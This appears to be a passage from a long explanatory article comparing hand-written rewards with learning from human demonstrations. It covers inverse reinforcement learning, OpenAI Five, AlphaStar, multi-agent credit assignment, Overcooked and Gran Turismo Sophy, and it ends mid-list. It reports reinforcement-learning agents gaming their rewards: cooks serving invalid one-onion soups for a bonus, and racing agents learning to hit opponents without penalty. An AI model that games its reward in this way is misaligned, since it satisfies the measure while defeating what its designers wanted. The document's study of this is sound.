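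To choose among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, Ng and Russell added a preference for small rewards that penalise departures from the demonstrator's actions as heavily as possible. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the recordings provide no evidence that the demonstrator's real reward has this form.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert well without identifying the reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car, the features might be its speed, its lane and whether it has hit something. The return of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same totals earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's totals does as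 well as the expert on the true reward. The algorithm alternates between finding weights under which the expert earns a higher return than every policy trained so far and training a new policy on those weights. It stops when the difference in return between the expert and the best of these policies is small.

This saves the designer from tuning weights, but someone still has to list the features. If the list for the dinner table covers dishes, collisions and breakages but not noise, a robot can match the expert on every item and still wake the children. The guarantee also applies only to the task in the recordings. The final weights may be as wrong as a reward of 0.1 at the door, and an agent that relies on them after the task changes has no such guarantee.

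### What the maximum-entropy version settles

Different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same feature totals, so matching them does not determine a single policy. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, as a popular answer to the ambiguity. Among all the distributions over behaviour that match the totals, it picks the most random one. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a whole episode $\tau$ then depends on its total reward:

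$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

Better episodes are more likely, but worse ones still happen, so the method can learn from how often a demonstrator makes each choice. Suppose the robot at the window chooses once per recording, and goes to the door in 88 recordings out of 100. Going is then worth about 2 points more than staying, since $\ln(88/12) \approx 2$. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts an even split.

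The method determines the difference between the two options' rewards but not their level, so rewards of 0 and 2 fit exactly as well as 5 and 7. Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the fit either, because the $-\Phi(s_0)$ it adds to every return cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

That ambiguity is harmless as long as the extra reward depends on the state the agent reaches. But many methods infer a reward that depends only on the current state and action, not the next state. Any potential in such a reward is averaged over the next states that were likely during the demonstrations. If heavier cups start slipping from the gripper, that average is out of date, and the extra reward may favour the wrong action.

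The Edinburgh slides also suggest intervention, or observing the demonstrator in different tasks. For example, subtracting 1 point when the robot's demonstrator moves would show whether reaching the door is worth losing that point. This narrows down the reward, but it requires new demonstrations for each variation.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these methods rely on an assumption about how a demonstrator's behaviour reflects what they want. The common assumptions are either that the demonstrator acts optimally or that they make random errors, which become rarer as the stakes rise. If people are twice as erratic as the learner assumes, the same 88 choices out of 100 imply a gap of 4 points rather than 2.

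In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard models before the learner draws false conclusions about the reward. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that a very slight mistake in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

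For example, a learner may assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose a demonstrator takes 5 points now rather than 10 points three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later prize is worth only 3.4 points to them now, so the choice makes sense. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the later prize is at most 5.2 points. More recordings will not correct this error, because the demonstrator will make the same choice every time.

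### Is the reward worth recovering?

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem and made the original case for taking on these difficulties. Russell argued, as Yu and colleagues do later, that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does and carries over better to new conditions. If ten dishes can each be on the table or in the tub, there are 1,024 arrangements, and a policy needs an action for every one, even before accounting for the position of the robot's arms. A reward can just count the dishes in the tub. If the table gets longer, the old policy may send the robot's arm to the wrong spot, but the count still describes the task.

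The argument is persuasive for the true reward, but an inferred reward may be different. A reward of 1 point for doing whatever the demonstrator did in each state also explains the recordings perfectly. Its description is as long as the policy's, and it is no more useful than the policy on a longer table. Even with the right reward, the agent has to train again to learn what to do.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked in *Learning from Demonstrations* whether estimating a reward is worth the trouble, and their theoretical answer was no. They proved that a clone's shortfall is at most proportional to its error rate divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this multiplies the error rate by 10,000, the same factor as $T^2$ for a 100-step task. The comparable bound for an inverse method contained the same kind of error plus another from estimating the demonstrator's feature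 totals, so on this comparison going through a reward only adds error.

Their experimental results were more mixed. The researchers generated 100 random problems with 50 to 100 states each, computed an expert policy for each problem, and trained one cloning method and two inverse methods on a single recording of 50 to 500 steps. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, cloning did better as the recordings grew longer. The inverse methods did better when at most one pair in fifty had a nonzero reward, and better still when the reward depended only on the state. Piot and colleagues suggest that when rewards are everywhere, a wrong action matters little because similar rewards soon follow, while a reward spread over so many pairs takes a lot of data to estimate.

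They then changed the probabilities of moving between states, with 50 variations of each problem. Cloning remained the better choice when rewards were everywhere. When rewards were sparse or depended only on the state, the inverse methods, given enough data, did better in the altered problems than an exact copy of the expert's original policy. Cloning can at best reproduce that policy, so Russell's argument held for tasks where the reward was simple.

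The test conditions favoured inferred rewards. The problems were small, the demonstrators were optimal, and the changes affected how likely some moves were but added no new ones. Piot and colleagues also used complete knowledge of the altered problem to compute the best policy for each inferred reward. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would lack that knowledge, so it would have to practise there, or in an accurate simulator, before it could use the reward.

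## What did Dota 2 and StarCraft II show?

Two projects from 2019 tested hand-written rewards and human recordings on complex video games, using far more computing power than the experiments described so far. OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, learned to play Dota 2 from a hand-written dense reward, without recordings of human games. AlphaStar, built by DeepMind, learned to play StarCraft II by first cloning human players and then practising, mainly for the reward of winning. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players.

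Both systems are no longer current, but their teams described in detail how they specified the task and what happened when they left out part of the specification. This makes them the closest thing to a natural experiment on reward design versus learning from demonstrations at this scale, although they also differed in many other ways.

### The reward behind OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 actions for each hero (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one neural network controlled a team's five heroes. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games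 against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

The game itself defines only one outcome, which is who wins. The team's reward had 21 entries, including these:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
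| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |

The deduction for a kill partly offsets the points a hero earns from the gold and experience that the kill brings. If a kill brings 300 of each, the hero earns 1.8 points for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, and the deduction reduces the total from 2.4 to 1.8. The designers therefore had to consider how the terms added up as well as what each one was worth.

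The team also had to decide how much a hero's health should affect the reward. A hero with a fraction $x$ of full health has a health score of $(x + 1 - (1-x)^4)/2$, and the reward rises or falls by twice the change in that score. Losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by 0.56 points and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44, so the penalty is steepest near death. The team chose this curve once and never tuned it.

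*Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an earlier account of the reward, describes each hero's reward as the increase in a score from one moment to the next. Potential-based shaping has nearly the same form, but Berner and colleagues note that its guarantees do not apply here. One difference is that a hero earns points for gaining gold and keeps them when the gold is spent or lost, so these points accumulate over the game instead of cancelling.

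The team then made two corrections to the raw points. The first subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \text{enemies}} r_j$$

Without this correction, both teams could score well by collecting gold without fighting. If all ten heroes gained 1,000 gold, each would earn 6 points, but neither team would be closer to winning. With the correction, each earns zero. The designer also doesn't need to write separate rewards for defence, because a team loses points whenever the enemy destroys one of its towers.

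The second correction reduces rewards as the game goes on. Heroes become so powerful that most of the gold and kills come late, so without an adjustment, training would concentrate on the late game. The team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. Gaining 1,000 gold in the opening moments earns almost 6 points, more than winning does, but 40 minutes later it earns only 0.8.

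### Team spirit

Each side has five heroes, so the designers also had to decide who gets the reward when one hero does something useful. If only that hero gets it, the others have no reason to help. If all five share it equally, credit assignment gets harder, because each hero's reward depends mostly on what its teammates did.

The team's answer was a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, which it called team spirit. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero's final reward is

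$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At $\tau = 0.2$, the earner receives $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$ and each teammate receives 0.04. At $\tau = 0.97$, the earner receives 0.224 and each teammate 0.194. The total is 1 point in both cases, but at $\tau = 0.97$ a hero gains almost as much from a teammate's success as from its own.

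dfarhi gives these two values as the start and end of the schedule in mid-2018, and the final paper gives 0.3 and 1. The heroes first learned to look after themselves and only later to play for the team. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the very beginning, and 0.5 did better once the agents had some skill. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to be best late in training, since it matches the real objective, but they did not run that comparison.

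Another part of the reward mattered less than its designers had thought. Early agents tended to move as a group of five, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources elsewhere on the map. The team responded by randomly assigning heroes to certain lanes (the paths between the two bases) and deducting 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. In a later experiment, agents trained without these assignments did about as well.

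### Winning as the only reward

The team also tried removing all the intermediate rewards, which required changing the discount factor. In the ordinary runs at this scale, future rewards were discounted over a horizon of about three minutes, so at the start of a 45-minute game the reward for winning counted for less than a millionth of its full value. For the experiment, the team extended the horizon to an hour, so the reward for winning kept nearly half its value.

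The team measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system based on game results. On their scale, an agent that acts at random is rated 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. The agent trained only on wins and losses reached 155. The team's hand-scripted bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254.

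Berner and colleagues were surprised that the agent learned to play this well. It was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. It also needed far more practice than an agent trained on the dense reward at the same scale.

The champion version had ten months of development and much more computing power, so the gap between 155 and 254 does not measure the benefit of the dense reward. Equal gains on the scale also do not represent equal amounts of learning, because it is easier to learn to beat a bad opponent consistently than a good one. The team rated every agent on the final version of the game, which favoured agents that had trained on it.

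OpenAI (2018) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment, which used a version of the game with one hero on each side. An agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly than one with a shaped reward. It reached a rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best agent with a shaped reward. These ratings use a different scale from the 155, so they cannot be compared with it.

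In both versions of the game, the intermediate rewards saved a great deal of training. Nobody ran the win-only version at full scale, so it is unknown whether they were necessary. At least one reward for a specific skill was unnecessary. In the one-hero game, the team had used a special reward to teach creep blocking, or standing in the way of one's own troops to slow them down. A two-against-two model later left to train over a holiday learned creep blocking without that reward.

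### One reward, more than twenty surgeries

OpenAI Five suggests that a hand-written reward doesn't always have to be rewritten when a task changes. Berner and colleagues say that they constructed the reward once, at the start, from team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor tweaks when game versions changed. During the ten months of training, Valve, the game's publisher, released three major updates with new items, new abilities and a changed map. The team also kept adding heroes, items and actions that it had earlier left out.

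The two published tables largely support this, as the rewards changed little in the nine months of development between July 2018 and the final version. The weights for gold, experience, health, mana, kills, deaths, towers and barracks stayed the same, and winning and destroying the ancient were together worth 10 points in both tables. The later table has three new entries, including one for losing the courier that carries a team's items. The bonus for killing one's own troops to deprive the enemy of them is slightly smaller, and the bonus of 0.16 for landing the final blow on an enemy soldier became a deduction of 0.16.

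The network needed much more work. An update could add inputs that the old network had no place for, and training a new one from scratch each time would have been too slow. The team developed a set of methods for altering a trained network without losing its skill, which it called surgery. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, and the designers want to add new inputs, such as the time until certain monsters appear. They extend the matrix with zeros:

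$$\hat{W} = [\,W \;\; 0\,]$$

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so the inputs have no effect at first and the network plays exactly as before. Training then changes those weights if the inputs are useful.

New actions and rules required a different approach, because no choice of weights could guarantee that the network would play as it had before. The team phased most of them in, slowly raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. When it added buyback, which lets a dead hero pay to return immediately, without phasing it in, the network used the action badly. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback.

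The team carried out over twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many that failed. It added one of the last game updates to the project only eight days before the match against the champions. By a rough estimate, retraining after every major surgery would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

Surgery left the network less skilled, however, than training from scratch would have. After the match, the team trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game, which took two months and about a fifth of the computing power. The new network won over 98% of its games against the version that had undergone the surgeries. But the reward had barely changed, and most of the surgeries dealt with what the network observed. A policy cloned from recordings would have needed the same kind of work when its inputs changed.

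A stable reward can still be wrong. OpenAI disclosed that the code behind the agents that beat amateur teams in 2018 contained a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The penalty may have done little harm because it applied only late in the game, to heroes who had already collected a lot of experience, and so affected few decisions. OpenAI published a training curve with the bug fixed, but it had fixed other faults at the same time, so the curve does not show how much harm this one did. The bug is evidence that agents can play well despite a serious error in a dense reward. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a reward is correct.

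Another discovery suggests a less obvious mismatch between the reward and the goal of winning. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training had not found this improvement because it barely affected the shaped reward, even though it helped the agent win.

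The reward could also interact badly with items in the game. The Divine Rapier is a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies, and anyone can then pick it up. In the run from scratch, where the weapon was available from the beginning, the agents got worse as they started to use it, and they kept improving when the team banned it. The original run didn't have this problem. The team suspects this was because it had introduced the weapon only after raising team spirit to 1, when the heroes were already sharing their rewards equally.

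### How AlphaStar used human games

StarCraft II usually has two players, who each gather resources, construct buildings and command an army of up to hundreds of units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why trial and error works poorly here. For an agent that has learned to fight with ground units, switching to aircraft requires a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. If it builds aircraft before it knows how to use them, it will lose more often, so it has little chance of discovering a good air strategy.

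The team began with behavioural cloning, using 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. It trained a separate policy for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings. It then refined the policies on 16,000 games won by much stronger players, which raised the win rate against the game's "elite" built-in bot from 87% to 96% in one match-up. On the official online ladder, playing under anonymous accounts, the policies were rated above about 84% of human players.

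This was better than some people had expected from the theory of compounding errors. Irpan, writing about an earlier version of the system in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, had not thought that cloning would work at all in a game with thousands of decisions. Irpan guessed that recordings from many players of different abilities already contain plenty of mistakes and examples of how to recover from them. If so, the replays supplied some of what DAgger gets by asking an expert to correct the clone.

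The policies then improved by reinforcement learning. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Human data continued to influence training in two ways:

- The agent received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the cloned policy. This is the KL penalty.
- In some games the agent also received a summary of a strategy taken from a human replay, together with a reward for following it. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units that the player made, known as the build order, and what else appeared during the game.

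The reward for following the build order used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. If the human made two workers and then a barracks, and the agent made one worker and then a barracks, the distance is 1. The team used a similar count to compare the rest of the summary. They turned on each of these rewards with a probability of 25%, so the agent practised many human strategies without having to copy one in every game.

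AlphaStar's reward therefore depended on more than the result of the game. Somebody had to decide that build orders were worth imitating and how to measure the difference between two of them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these statistics took knowledge of StarCraft. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, an earlier version also used hand-made incentives, such as giving some agents the goal of winning while building more of a particular unit.

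### What happened without the human data

To find out how much the recordings contributed, the team trained several versions in a simplified setting, with one map and one race. It measured their strength in Elo, a rating system from chess. On this scale, an agent that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and the elite bot 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
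| Cloning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with build-order statistics as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the easiest bot that plays the game. Cloning alone produced a far stronger agent. Using the clone only as a starting point for reinforcement learning added just 84 points, while using a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the clone throughout training added another 380. In this experiment, the recordings helped much more when they influenced the whole of training than when they only provided a starting point. However, the team added the measures in only one order, and the build-order statistics might have contributed more if they had come before the KL penalty.

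The low score without human data also reflects how short the experiment was. Each version trained for 10 billion steps, which the full system completed in less than three days of its 44-day run. An agent trained without human data might have caught up later, as the win-only agent in Dota 2 eventually overtook the scripted bot. The experiment shows that recordings made an enormous difference within 10 billion steps, but not that StarCraft is impossible to learn without them.

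The StarCraft II experiments also lack a comparison with a designed dense reward. The version without human data had neither the recordings nor the rewards based on them, and it was given no substitute rewards, such as points for gathering resources or destroying buildings. Its score of 149 therefore shows how hard it is to learn StarCraft from wins and losses alone, but not whether recordings work better than a reward like OpenAI Five's.

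Recordings take work to prepare, too. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt much of AlphaStar's method at Tencent, using 309,571 replays of a single race. The same command in a replay could mean different things for different units, so they had to translate the recorded actions first. A policy trained on the original mix of actions beat the elite bot in 68% of games. Giving rare actions more weight and very common ones less raised this to 85%. Choosing those weights takes much the same kind of design effort as tuning a reward.

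The recordings also did not make up for a smaller computing budget. Han and colleagues' system processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. When Han and colleagues followed AlphaStar's training method, with the same kinds of reward, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks. They got better results by training extra opponents on particular human strategies and by writing rules for certain critical situations, such as which units are effective against which. After 57 days, the improved agent won all 24 of its games against two players ranked Master and 11 of 12 against two ranked Grandmaster, the top league.

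### Comparing the two systems

In 2019, OpenAI used 21 hand-written reward entries for Dota 2, while DeepMind used replays and the final result for StarCraft II. These approaches are hard to compare directly because the two teams were solving different problems. Strategy in StarCraft stays hidden at first and can go in many directions, whereas Irpan suggests that in Dota 2 the choice of heroes settles much of it before play begins. Human examples of different strategies may therefore be more valuable in StarCraft. They can still be useful in Dota 2's genre, where *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) reports human-level play from supervised learning in *Honor of Kings*.

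The number of agents also differed. OpenAI Five's reward table was longer partly because the system had to divide rewards among five heroes. One AlphaStar policy commanded a whole army, so it needed no team spirit parameter.

Both systems also had human knowledge built in in other ways. OpenAI Five used hand-written scripts to buy items, choose which abilities to improve and control the courier, and it played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The team used records of what people usually buy to vary the items during training, and these were the only human game data in the system. AlphaStar learned comparable decisions about what to build, with help from the human build orders.

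The training opponents also differed. Self-play can cycle between strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. AlphaStar avoided this with a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In the simplified setting, adding these specialist opponents raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824 with no change in its use of human data. That gain is about twice what the build-order statistics had contributed, so the recordings alone do not explain AlphaStar's final strength.

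The computing power used to train the two systems is hard to compare. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, on up to 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 ordinary processor cores. AlphaStar trained for 44 days on 3,072 cores of Google's specialised chips and 50,400 ordinary cores. The final tests also differed, with OpenAI Five playing a match against a professional team and AlphaStar playing on a public ladder.

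The two projects differ in too many ways to show which approach is better or which takes less human work, and neither team reported how many hours it spent on its reward or its data. The experiments within each project are more informative because they compare results on the same game. In Dota 2, intermediate rewards made learning much faster, and one set of them lasted through months of updates with few changes. In StarCraft II, human data made a large difference to what an agent could learn in a fixed number of steps. These findings are compatible, and the Dota 2 result is evidence against the claim that dense rewards always need rewriting when the rules change.

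AlphaStar faced a milder change. The replays it learned from came from slightly older versions of the game than the one it played on the ladder, and it still reached the top league. But Blizzard, the game's publisher, had replaced some of the maps a few weeks before the test, and Vinyals and colleagues chose to play on the four that remained rather than retrain for the new ones. The results therefore don't show how well the cloned strategies would have worked on an unfamiliar map.

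Neither project added players to a system that was already trained. The nearest case is OpenAI's move from a one-hero game to a five-hero game. The team kept the general approach of rewarding gold, kills and similar events, and added team spirit and lane assignments. It did not have to write five separate rewards, because the heroes had the same goal and shared one network.

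## How does reward design change when agents are added?

Adding agents can make a task harder in two ways. The agents may need more practice to learn from the same reward, which takes more computing time. The designer may also have to write new reward terms and retune old ones, and only this human work counts as design effort.

### A shared reward gets noisier

Suppose $n$ robots clear the tables in a large hall, and each robot receives the team's total as its reward. If robot $i$ contributes $x_i$, the total is

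$$G = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

If the robots' contributions to a shared reward are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the total has variance $n\sigma^2$, and each robot accounts for $1/n$ of it. A robot's own work therefore causes half the variation in its reward on a team of two but only a tenth on a team of ten, and the rest is noise for that robot's learning. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise, but a team of ten needs about five times as many episodes as a team of two to detect the same improvement in one robot's behaviour.

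Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that algorithms relying solely on a global reward need, in the worst case, a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With local rewards, such as points for the dishes in a robot's own corner of the hall, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 then multiplies the examples needed by about 3 instead of 100.

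In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the noise in a game where each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources and all agents share a penalty for congestion. The variance of one agent's estimated policy update was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500. They also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers in a simulated data centre. With two agents, two standard algorithms did about as well as Yang and Liu's method. With ten, the standard algorithms scored around −29 and Yang and Liu's method scored −9.7 (closer to zero is better), even though the standard algorithms had trained for 2.5 times as many episodes.

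Yang and Liu's method gives each agent a second learning signal, calculated from an engineering model of a well-run system. The signal indicates whether the agent's own action moved the servers towards a balanced load. Teams of up to 1,500 agents trained with it came close to their final performance within ten episodes on average. However, a person has to derive the model for each new kind of system and check that moving towards the model's target helps. Yang and Liu also weighted the signal differently for small and large teams.

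In some tasks, adding agents also makes rewards rarer. If a team earns a reward only when every agent picks the right one of two actions, two agents choosing at random succeed one time in four, and ten succeed about one time in a thousand. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent and proves that the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the updates shrinks in this game, so low variance does not guarantee that a team can learn.

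*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, the information a shared reward carries about one agent's actions falls to zero as the team grows. Splitting the agents into several small teams can therefore work better than keeping one large team. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) instead removes terms that contribute nothing, on average, to an agent's update. Neither method requires the designer to write a new reward for each added agent.

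### Forty-five pairs and one rule

A group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so two agents form 1 pair and ten form 45. If all ten robots at the dinner table were different from one another, the designer might have to consider every pair, because a tall robot might block a short one's camera, or a heavy one might knock a light one over.

Interchangeable robots take much less design work because they can share one reward. The dinner table reward deducts 2 points when arms collide, and that rule covers any two of ten robots. If some robots carry dishes and others wash them, three kinds of pair may need their own terms: two carriers, two washers, or one of each. The number of terms therefore depends on the number of roles and kinds of encounter, and adding five more carriers need not increase it.

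The weights may still need retuning. Clearing all ten dishes earns the team 60 points, however many robots do it. Suppose each pair of robots collides once per episode on average. Two robots lose 2 points, but ten robots make 45 pairs and lose 90, so they would score higher by standing still. The designer doesn't need to write a new term, but must notice the problem, choose a smaller penalty and retrain the robots.

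### Difference rewards

A designer can also keep the team's objective as it is and calculate each agent's contribution to it. A difference reward compares what the team achieved with what it would have achieved without that agent:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is the whole situation, including what every agent did, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$. Suppose two drones can each watch one of two targets. Watching target A earns the team 10 points and watching target B earns 6. A second drone at the same target adds nothing.

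| Where the drones are | Team reward | Drone 1's difference reward | Drone 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone 1 at B, drone 2 at A | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Drone 1 at A, drone 2 at B | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Both at B | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When both drones watch A, a shared reward gives each of them 10 points, even though either could leave without lowering the team's reward. The difference reward gives each of them zero. If drone 1 then moves to B, its own reward and the team's both rise by 6. A drone's reward and the team's always change by the same amount when only that drone changes its choice, because the subtracted term does not depend on what that drone does. The subtraction also cancels the points that other drones earn at distant targets, which removes much of the noise from each drone's reward.

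The drones still have to coordinate. If both leave A at the same moment, they meet again at B and the team's reward falls to 6.

The formula stays the same for any number of agents, but applying it to ten agents means evaluating $G$ eleven times, once for the full team and once with each member removed. As Yang and Liu note, this requires access to the reward function or a simulator. A real event, such as a dinner party, can't be rerun with one robot removed.

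HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer tested difference rewards on up to 10,000 simulated sensors in *Combining reward shaping and hierarchies for scaling to large multiagent systems* (2016). Each sensor has a fixed error, positive or negative, and decides whether to switch on. The aim is for the active sensors' errors to cancel out. For example, two sensors with errors of −0.19 and 0.21 have an average error of 0.01, but switching on a third with an error of 0.54 raises the average to about 0.19.

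With up to 1,000 sensors, difference rewards did far better than a shared reward, in some cases by nearly three orders of magnitude. With more sensors, the basic version of difference rewards got worse. A sensor that stays off always has a difference reward of zero, whether or not staying off was a good choice. So sensors that received a few negative rewards early on tended to stay off, and with 10,000 sensors, fewer than a tenth were typically in use.

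A revised reward fixed this by comparing the result with the average over the sensor's own possible actions, so that staying off also earned a positive or negative reward. It kept working with 10,000 sensors. Grouping the sensors into teams, each with a controller that switched the whole team on or off, reduced the error by further orders of magnitude. The designers had to revise the reward for a much larger system, but they changed one formula that applied to every sensor.

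### Who gets the points in the kitchen

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used the soup-making game *Overcooked* to test whether it matters which agent receives a bonus. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the two cooks. One supplies the onions and dishes and the other works at the pots, so they can serve soup only by passing things across the counter.

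The game's built-in bonuses are worth 3 points for adding an ingredient to a pot, 3 for fetching a needed dish and 5 for collecting cooked soup. Each bonus goes to the cook who performs the action. Urgun and Gungor compared this arrangement with one that splits every bonus equally between the cooks. They trained five pairs of cooks on each version for 409,600 time steps per pair, then tested every pair in 30 episodes of 400 steps, counting only the points for correct soups.

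Pairs of cooks trained with shared bonuses had an average return of 65.6, or a little over three soups per episode at 20 points each. When only the acting cook received the bonuses, the average was 0.4. Returns varied a lot among the pairs with shared bonuses (standard deviation 32.7), but sharing gave the higher return in all five comparisons. Cooks trained without bonuses scored zero.

The likely reason is that the supplier gets no bonus for passing an onion across the counter. The other cook gets the 3 points for putting it in the pot, and the shared reward for a finished soup comes too late and too rarely to teach the supplier much. Urgun and Gungor tested this with a second reward that gave 4.5 points to the cook who placed an ingredient and 1.5 to the supplier, equivalent to a team spirit of 0.5 in OpenAI Five's terms. When they gave all 6 points to the cook who placed it, keeping the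 team's total bonus for each action the same, the return fell by 67.7 points, again to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

The built-in bonuses also have a loophole. In the version of the game the researchers used, cooks can start cooking before the recipe is complete, and the 5-point bonus applies to any cooked soup. In 150 test episodes, five more pairs of cooks trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid. Of these, 386 contained a single onion instead of three.

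Cooks trained with shared bonuses still exploited the loophole, delivering 1.2 invalid soups per episode alongside the valid ones. When a language model revised the built-in reward to penalise invalid soups, the cooks stopped making them but served no valid ones either. They began to serve valid soups after a further revision, which shared the credit for useful ingredient placements and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early.

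The final revised reward brought the average return to 87.2 in new training runs. The 95% interval for its advantage over the simple shared bonuses, which split the original points equally, is −8.8 to 50.3, so it may be no better.

These experiments had only two agents and five training runs per condition, so they do not show how the problem grows with team size. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor's algorithm keeps a separate reward for each agent, while many others train on the team's total. With those algorithms, it does not matter which agent receives a bonus, but every agent has to learn from the noisier shared signal.

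A second game shows how shaping that makes sense for one agent can mislead a team. Two agents have to collect three pieces of food on a grid, and both must be next to a piece to pick it up. The hand-written shaping rewarded each agent for approaching its own nearest food. If the agents start in opposite corners, this can send them to different pieces, which neither can pick up alone. The average score was 0.66 out of 1 with this shaping and 0.70 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

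A revised reward, again written by a language model, gave more credit for bringing both agents closer to the same food, and the average rose to 0.88. The original hint was based on the distance from one agent to its nearest food, but the task depended on how soon both agents could reach the same piece.

### From driving alone to racing others

A car alone on a track cannot hit an opponent, so its reward can ignore other cars. With opponents, the designer must decide which kinds of contact are acceptable. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team handled this for Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that learned to race against top human players in the game *Gran Turismo Sport*.

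The team first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. This sometimes made the agents too cautious, so they braked around opponents or gave way when one approached. To demonstrate the problem, the team trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove around the track alone.

A fairer reward would penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The program could detect contact but could not determine who was to blame. In human races, officials called stewards make that judgement. The team considered training a classifier to imitate them but had too few labelled collisions. It then wrote rules by hand, using the limited data and conversations with stewards. Under every version of these rules, the agents learned ways to hit an opponent without a penalty.

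Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, the agents were still pushing other cars out of the way and blocking too aggressively in an internal test. The team changed the reward to combine three penalties:

- A small penalty applied to any contact with another car, which prevented the agents from exploiting gaps in the rules about blame.
- A penalty for rear-ending a car grew with the square of the difference in speed, so hitting it twice as fast cost four times as much.
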